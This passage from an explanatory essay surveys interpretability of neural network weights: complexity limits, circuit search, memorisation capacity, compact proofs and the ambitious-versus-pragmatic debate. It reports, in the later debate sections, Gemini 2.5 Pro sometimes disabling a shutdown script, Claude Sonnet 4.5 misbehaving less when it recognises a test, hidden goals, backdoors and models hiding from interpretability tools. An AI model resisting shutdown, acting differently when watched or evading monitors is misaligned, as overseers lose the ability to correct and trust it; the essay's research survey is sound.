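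The subtitle of another follow-up, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), describes a similar picture, in which leading models can compile programs into weights and read input layers. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) have since built *WeightBench*, a benchmark of 42 tasks on networks from 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 on the full set. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell a difficult edit from an impossible one.

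## Theoretical limits on what weights can reveal

Better tools or faster computers might fix many of the failures described so far, but theorists have proved that some difficulties would remain. Each proof rests on assumptions that may not hold for trained networks.

### Easy questions about one unit, hard questions about many

*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) examines how hard it is to extract minimal rules from networks. Some set of rules always exists, since a table of every input and its output is one, but finding the shortest set is hard.

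A program that efficiently found the shortest rule for every network could also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. Nobody knows a method that always solves this problem efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The two problems are connected because a layered network can contain any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) is "not x", and one that computes ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) is the AND of n inputs. If a formula is never true, the shortest rule for its network is "never", so finding the shortest rule would show whether the formula can be true.

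*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer particular questions about a decision. The threshold unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 on inputs a, b and c and a threshold of 4 can illustrate these questions. When all three inputs are on, the sum is 7 and the unit fires.

- What is the smallest change that would alter the output? Turning off a leaves 4, which still reaches the threshold, but turning off a and b leaves 2. The answer is two inputs.
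- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the others do? The input a alone contributes only 3, but a and b together contribute 5, so they are enough. This is called a smallest sufficient reason.
- Does a given set of inputs settle the output? For b and c the answer is yes.
- If a stays on and the others vary, how many combinations make the unit fire? Three of the four do.

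| Question | Decision tree | Threshold unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the output | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that settles the output | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set settles the output | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Number of combinations that make it fire | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means an efficient method exists. NP-complete problems are as hard as satisfiability, and a proposed answer is quick to check but may be very slow to find. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer may require trying every setting of the remaining inputs. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions.

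The first three questions are easy for a threshold unit because a program can rank the inputs by how much each supports the current output and then test only the top few. No such ranking exists for a multilayer network, where the effect of one input depends on the others. Counting is hard for both, but an efficient program can approximate the count for a threshold unit, and can find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. For multilayer networks, an efficient approximation is impossible under standard assumptions, and small whole-number weights don't make exact counting easier.

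The first column shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for a decision tree than for a threshold unit. This will surprise anyone who extracts a tree to get a model that is simple to query.

Most of the hardness for multilayer networks already appears with a few layers. But Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further unproven assumption holds. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found that determining how much of an input could change without altering the decision is also easier for threshold units than for multilayer networks.

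These questions cover inputs that the network will never receive, so *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts them to inputs that resemble the training data. But recognising such inputs may take a multilayer network. The questions can then be as hard to answer for a classifier that is a single threshold unit as they are for that multilayer network.

The theorems measure interpretability by the computation needed to answer questions about a network's decisions, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition. By this standard, a threshold unit with 21 unrelated weights is highly interpretable, although a reader may learn little from it. The questions are also about one decision at a time, not the general rule a network follows.

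### Searching for the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to find circuits inside a neural network. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work on every input. The search stays hard in shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. Finding a circuit is no easier when the other neurons' activations are replaced with values from different inputs instead of being removed.

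A program can find a sufficient circuit, though not necessarily the smallest one, by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change form the circuit. It can't do without the neuron whose removal changed the output, but other neurons in it may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They argue that popular circuit-finding programs, which also remove one component at a time, probably find quasi-minimal circuits rather than the smallest ones. That would explain why published circuits often contain parts they don't need, and why some stop matching the network on new inputs.

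### Worst cases and trained networks

These proofs show that no efficient method works on *every* network. They rely on networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and a network trained on text may contain no such puzzles. Satisfiability is also hard in the worst case, yet modern programs routinely solve very large formulas from chip design. Adolfi and colleagues point out that those programs can be used on the single-input version of their circuit problem, although probably not on the version for all inputs.

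A researcher can also settle for a weaker result than the theorems cover. If the smallest circuit has 12 neurons, one with 14 may be nearly as informative. Some networks also have a structure that makes the search easier. For example, extracting M-of-N rules replaced an exponential search because the weights fell into groups. Researchers who train networks to have sparse weights are trying to create such structure.

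Adolfi and colleagues accept that ordinary trained networks could have a helpful structure too, but say the evidence so far is against it, citing disagreements between existing methods and the unfaithful circuits these methods find. I think this evidence is weak, because a poor search method would produce the same failures even in a network with a helpful structure. The theorems don't settle whether any particular trained network has one.

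Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, the maker of a network can hide some behaviours from any efficient inspection of its weights. The worst case is therefore a greater concern when somebody has a reason to cause it.

### Several explanations of one network

A search that succeeds may still return one explanation out of many. The two ways of computing XOR described earlier can exist side by side in a single network with four hidden units:

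- h₁ fires when a is on and b is off.
- h₂ fires when b is on and a is off.
- h₃ fires when at least one of them is on.
- h₄ fires when both are on.

The output unit fires when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄ ≥ 1.

| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

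If we remove h₃ and h₄, the network still computes XOR, and the explanation is "one input without the other, either way round". If we remove h₁ and h₂ instead, it still computes XOR, but the explanation is "at least one input, and not both". Both circuits are exact on every input and equally small, but they share no hidden units. This ambiguity is deeper than the one created by symmetries that reorder or rescale units. It also differs from the case of modular addition, where the rival algorithms mostly came from separate networks.

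In 2025, researchers listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean rules such as XOR. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit had several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place.

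Weights can settle some of these disputes. In the circuit with h₃ and h₄, recorded activations fit both "h₃ and not h₄" and "exactly one of h₃ and h₄", because h₄ never fires without h₃. The output weights show that if h₄ fired alone, the sum would be −1 and the output unit would stay off, so only "h₃ and not h₄" describes the unit correctly.

Stricter tests also reduce the number of candidates. Braun and colleagues require that any set of parts that includes the needed ones give the same output. This rules out the circuit with h₁ and h₂, since switching h₃ back on makes the output fire when both inputs are on. The circuit with h₃ and h₄ passes, but it is incomplete because it implies that the network will fail without h₃, when h₁ and h₂ are then enough to give the right answers. Only the longer description, with all four units, predicts the result of every such experiment.

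Another response is that an explanation need not be unique if it is good enough for its purpose. Someone who only wants to know which rule the network computes can use either circuit, because both compute XOR. But someone who wants to disable the rule needs to know about both, since removing one pair of units leaves the other working.

### How long a complete description must be

Even a unique explanation could be too long to be useful. Researchers have estimated its minimum length by measuring how much arbitrary information a network can store.

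Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of made-up people. Each person had a randomly drawn birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), subject of study (100) and employer (263). Specifying one combination takes about 47 bits, and no pattern in the data reduces that number. They calculated the least information a model must contain from how accurately it had learned these facts. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each biography took up roughly 23 parameters, not counting the name.

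Storing 2 bits per parameter required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on sequences of random tokens. A token drawn from a list of 2,048 normally takes 11 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, a code based on the model's predictions needs only 1 bit, which is 10 fewer. The team added up these reductions over the training data, and increased the amount of data until the total stopped growing. The models reached about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead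 of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Newer estimates vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the published range as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 in its own family of transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a trained model, and found at least 2 bits per adapter weight for one model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a smaller model and the largest data set, the same method measured zero. Training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode new random sequences from 1,068 to about 840, but the method counts only reductions below 704. Each figure shows what a particular training procedure achieved, and a better one might store more.

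The random facts a network has memorized set a minimum length for any complete description of it. If someone can recover a certain number of bits of these facts by questioning the network, the description must contain at least as many bits, because they could recover the same facts from the description. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Minimum length for a trillion parameters |
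|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |

For comparison, the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The calculation assumes that the estimates hold at this size and that training has filled the network to capacity. Neither assumption is certain. Morris and colleagues tabulate capacity for networks with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. Larger models also memorise a sequence after fewer presentations, according to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), so the number of exposures a fact needs may differ in a very large model. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, which has patterns, the models memorised particular passages until they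 reached capacity, then began to replace some of that memorised content with patterns that apply more widely.

Replacing a table with a rule can make a description much shorter. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, while the rule that generates it fits on one line. A network that has learned the rule therefore needs a much shorter description than one that has memorised the table, even if the two give identical answers. The biographies can't be shortened like this, but the procedure for using them might reduce to finding the person's name and returning the date stored with it.

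So the minimum applies to a description of everything a network has stored. A reader who wants to know how the network uses its facts may not need the facts themselves, but the measurements don't show that a description without them would be short. They also don't show what that description would have to include, because much of what a language model learns, such as which phrases are idiomatic, falls between a general rule and a list of separate facts.

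### From a reading to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretations of small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters.

The team read the products of the weight matrices. The query-key product gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of which number comes last. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the input is 40, 39, 12 and 5, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention. The output-value product then copies whatever the head attends to.

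A proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network, the accuracy is at least as high as this number. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation the program performs. Apart from the weights, the proof needs only a statement of which inputs count, and in this case all combinations count equally.

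| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding: run all 16,777,216 inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs fewer checks because the contributions of the attended numbers add up. The input 9, 3, 5, 2 is in effect an average of 9, 3, 3, 2 and 9, 5, 5, 2. If the network is right on both, it must be right on 9, 3, 5, 2, so the program needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The third proof reduces the checks further. Since small numbers receive little attention, it treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes that the most harmful one is present. As a result, it counts some correct answers as possible errors. The networks are right 99.92% of the time, so most of the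 gap between 70.2% and 100% consists of cases the proof could not settle.

Understanding a network shortens proofs about it by removing the need to check cases separately. The team also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally better for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation more strictly than ablation on sample inputs, because it must hold even in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

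This strictness means that unexplained noise can greatly weaken a guarantee. In the query-key product, the part that ranks numbers by size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest part, so ignoring the rest causes only a small error. But computing the whole product takes time. When the team simplified each matrix in the product to save time, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

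Suppose, for example, that every layer adds up 100 small errors of random sign. Their total is typically about 10 times the size of one error, but it can be as much as 100 times. After three such layers, the typical error has grown by a factor of 1,000 and the worst-case error by a factor of a million. The choice of bound can matter as much as the explanation. With one simplification of the direct path from the last number to the output, a careful bound on the leftover part gave a guarantee of 63.3%, while a cruder bound gave 0.0003%.

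Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in real networks. If so, short proofs may be out of reach for deep networks even when the main algorithm is clear. They suggest settling for estimates that treat leftover errors as typical instead of worst-case, which would give up the guarantee a proof provides.

Other researchers have since written proofs of this kind for transformers that learned modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, but that people wrote the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to extending them to larger models.

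Two newer approaches work on larger networks by proving less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from an observation about one input and proves that it holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input, in transformers of the size people pretrain. In one example, a standard gradient-based measure ranks one of two attention heads as less important, which would make it the one to remove, but only that head's attention follows the relevant token when the input changes.

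*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver to search for counterexamples to claims about circuits for closing quotes and brackets. For a network the size of GPT-2, this required removing the normalisation, replacing the circuit's attention heads with short programs and adjusting how the rest of the network uses their outputs. The solver then verified a quote-closing circuit with only three connections. With the original attention heads, a bracket-closing circuit matched the network exactly only if it included all 144 heads. The guarantees cover a limited set of inputs and apply to the altered network, not the original trained network.

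## Whether large models can be read in full, and whether they need to be

Proofs of this kind cover small networks or small parts of larger ones, and researchers disagree about whether to aim for more. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Within days, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argued for continuing.

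The dispute is hard to follow because "understanding a model" can mean different things. It can mean a full reading, which explains what every weight contributes, or a targeted reading, which explains only the parts that matter for one question, such as why a model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". It can also mean ruling out a behaviour by showing that no input, or hardly any, will produce it.

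A correct full reading would make the other two much easier, but they don't always require one. For example, suppose the threshold unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 on a, b and c and a threshold of 5 has 100 more inputs, whose positive weights add up to 0.5. With a off, the sum can't exceed 4.5, so we know the unit never fires without a, and we don't have to read the 100 small weights. If their positive weights added up to 1.5, the limit would be 5.5, which wouldn't rule out the unit firing without a, even if those inputs never came on together in practice.

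### What tests on chosen inputs leave open

If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times daily, and the estimate holds only for requests that resemble the tests. A backdoor that needs five particular tokens in a row is even harder to find with random tests, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ such sequences.

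Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers edited the model's activations by subtracting a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

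A full reading of the weights would show when the model misbehaves, including under conditions no tester thought of. On a small scale, researchers used the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse network to find inputs that made the network fail.

### The case for a full reading

Gao compares studying a model from the outside with debugging a program by adding print statements. Each experiment yields a few bits of information, and together they can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks looking inside the model matters most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, such as when a model may be scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims). Gao also expects future systems to differ a lot from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of telling when it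 will stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao points to a 2022 study of how a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit found in that study had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and the study didn't try to explain the MLPs. In weight-sparse networks, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours that Gao considers roughly as complex. The comparison is uneven, as Gao acknowledges, because the sparse networks were trained to be readable. Their circuits also come from the pruning method that Drori later criticised.

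Gao's next goal is a readable GPT-1, the 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2018. Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will recur in larger ones and make them quicker to read, but admits that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse networks are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field has devised. Gao takes this to mean that the tests leave plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means that nobody has fully read even a small language model.

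A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if the person only had to answer particular questions, with plenty of time for each, being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again involves all the detail. Settling for a probable answer helps less than it might, because some components compensate when a researcher removes another, and some attention heads push the model away from the correct output. The commenter added that anyone who settles for probable answers has more or less accepted the pragmatists' position.

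Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that using an interpretability tool to correct a model also gives the model an incentive to hide from that tool. A deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause, and might be harder to hide from. The commenter thought the research should be judged by where it could lead after ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

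The objection is strong against attempts to read a whole model or to rule out behaviours. It is weaker against targeted readings, because Braun and colleagues predicted the main effect of their emoticon edit without explaining the rest of the model.

Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition at Goodfire, has a different reason for being ambitious. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, he argued that the parameters, together with the architecture and nonlinearities, are the algorithm a network has learned, while the activations are partly "along for the ride". Activations may form separate clusters for cats in different positions, even if the network treats them all simply as cats. Sharkey hopes that dividing up the weights will reveal which distinctions the network uses. A model might also deceive people in many situations where the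 activations look different but the deception relies on the same weights. A monitor could then watch for the use of those weights, though nobody has yet found such a component of the weights.

Braun and colleagues describe how such work might grow into a full reading. Researchers would combine explanations of single prompts into explanations of narrow subjects, such as closing brackets, and then of broader ones. The team also suggests ranking the parts of a model by how much they matter on each input, rather than sorting them into needed and unneeded. A reader could then choose between a short, rough account and a long, accurate one.

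Sharkey concedes that no decomposition is the true one, because each cuts a continuous object into discrete parts. A more practical problem is that VPD depends on data, so it could miss a part that matters only on unusual inputs. This matters little when explaining a known behaviour, but it is a serious limitation when trying to rule out a behaviour.

### The case that large models resist reading

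Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole approach is mistaken. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, they say, a much simpler model could probably do the same job. A shorter explanation also has to leave out the rare cases where the risks often lie.

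A paragraph probably couldn't explain a language model. Estimates of how many facts models memorise suggest that a complete description would take up many gigabytes. But a useful explanation doesn't have to be short. Engineers can maintain a program with millions of lines of code even if none of them has read all of it, because they can look up the part they need. This works if the parts are reasonably separate, but interference between features makes that doubtful for neural networks.

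Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Other methods looked promising but failed when tested. In 2020, for example, researchers found that some maps of the "important" parts of an image hardly changed even after layers of the network were replaced with random values.

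Most of the failures the article lists involve methods that study activations or inputs, so they are weaker evidence about reading weights. The article also predates weight-sparse transformers and VPD, which show progress in research on weights, but in models about a thousand times smaller than Chinchilla.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers have used to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Using these patterns can change what a model does without explaining its weights, but even if the change works on tested inputs, the old behaviour may remain on others.

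### The pragmatic turn

The change of direction is notable because Nanda had led one of the most complete readings of a trained network, the work on addition modulo 113. According to a summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if developers combine it with other techniques. Taken literally, those figures mean missing a concept about one time in five. A monitor with that miss rate could still be useful, but developers could not use it to rule out the presence of a concept.

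Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. Current models write out long chains of reasoning, call tools and act over many turns, so a reader has to explain much more than one pass through the network. Methods that rewrite activations as a few features still leave large errors. Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to replace frontier models. The team now judges methods by their performance on concrete tasks and starts with the simplest one that might work.

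The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is its main example. The direction the researchers subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate methods did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

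The best support for partial readings in auditing comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The colleagues found it without anything like a full reading of the model. But they also had a data set that contained some of the suspicious training documents, and Google DeepMind doubts that the same approach would work on a real hidden goal.

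In all these cases the researchers found or explained something. An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because partial methods may have missed the part that matters. Even the 8% figure leaves some doubt, since subtracting the direction might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely.

The team suspects that networks contain some structure people can understand and a long tail of messy heuristics, which it is willing to leave unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases therefore applies to pragmatic methods as much as to ambitious ones.

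Critics worry about what research the pragmatic approach will discourage. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing every method with simple alternatives favors the methods that win the comparison, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. Google DeepMind's approach allows tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. Its answer to whether it is giving up begins "Maybe?", but it calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it.

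### A network with 432 weights

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, responded to the debate with a set of tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they could not fully explain another with 432 parameters.

Both are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and pick out the position of the second largest. The smallest network of this kind has ten weights and handles lists of two. In a perfect version that ARC wrote by hand, the two hidden units end up holding

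ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If the list is 3, 5, they hold 2 and 0, and the network outputs that the first number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same. In some regions of the input, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

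ARC also has a test for full understanding, which counts the coincidences in an explanation in bits. A weight having the right sign counts as one bit, because a coin toss would get it right half the time. Two numbers agreeing to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The explanation of the ten-weight network comes to about 40 bits. ARC calls an understanding full if this total is no greater than the amount of selection that training performed, also measured in bits. An explanation that lists what a network does in every region of its input would fail the test for deep networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

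The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of these holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Most of the other units have too many strong connections to be analyzed separately in this way. ARC's researchers could write their own network for the task, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but they couldn't match most of the trained units to it. They also couldn't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as they could estimate it by sampling.

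This standard is much stricter than the one most researchers use, and a targeted reading can be useful without meeting it. But language models can easily do the tasks these networks learned, so a full reading of a language model would presumably have to explain something at least as complicated. ARC's long-term plan avoids human reading. ARC wants algorithms that use a network's structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare behaviour. Such algorithms would directly address the problem of ruling out behaviours, even if no person could follow the calculation.

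### Cost and labour at frontier size

Nobody has tried either sparse training or VPD on a frontier model. The last column of the table is an extrapolation that assumes the ratios measured on small models would stay the same, and they may not.

| Cost | Measured so far | Extrapolated to a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse network instead of a dense one | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 frontier training runs |
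| Decomposing a trained model with VPD | At least twice the computation used for training, for a model with 67 million parameters | At least two frontier training runs |
| Number of parts to read after decomposition | About 10,000 for 28 million weights | About 360 million |
| Reading one circuit by hand | About a day, for simple circuits in sparse networks | Unknown |

The VPD figure is a rough count that covers only the importance network, which has eight times as many weights as the model and is trained on a quarter as many tokens. It leaves out the repeated runs of the model itself. The ratio could rise if larger models need larger importance networks, or fall substantially if researchers decompose a model only for a narrow set of texts, which would suit a targeted reading.

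Human labour looks like a bigger obstacle. One person would need about 30,000 working years to examine 360 million parts at ten minutes each, not counting time to study how the parts interact. The one-day figure for circuits can't be used to estimate the total, because researchers chose simple circuits and nobody knows how many circuits a large model contains. The months of work on Chinchilla may be a better guide to the effort ordinary large models require.

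Automated researchers could change this part of the calculation most. Braun and colleagues traced their circuits by hand and plan to automate the work. A language model that used 2,000 tokens to describe each of 360 million parts would use about 700 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost roughly $700,000, far less than a frontier training run.

Checking the descriptions would be harder than writing them. In the strictest automated test of single weights, only 15% of the weights passed, even in the sparsest network. A person couldn't read 360 million descriptions, so another model would have to search and summarise them, and people would need a reason to trust that model.

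### Distilling networks into verified code

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way around this problem of trust. Developers would train a network, have an AI system extract what the network had learned as ordinary code, prove that the code meets a specification, and then run the code in place of the network. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI system, but a short, simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

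The code doesn't have to be faithful to the network. If the two behave differently, the proof still applies, because people will use the code instead of the network. The proposal aims to rule out behaviours without anyone having to understand every line.

Tegmark later helped develop MIPS, whose verified program for binary addition is a small example of this plan. But MIPS succeeded only on tiny recurrent networks, so it offers little evidence about language models. Code extracted from a large model might also consist mostly of tables of learned numbers, and proving things about that code could be as hard as proving them about the original weights.

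Even with perfect extraction, a proof requires an exact statement of what the code must or must not do. Such a statement exists for addition, but nobody knows how to write one for "never helps anyone build a weapon", because whether an answer helps depends on who reads it and what they already know. Developers can state some narrower rules exactly, such as a ban on contacting any computer outside an approved list. They can also try to enforce such rules with ordinary software around the model, without reading its weights.
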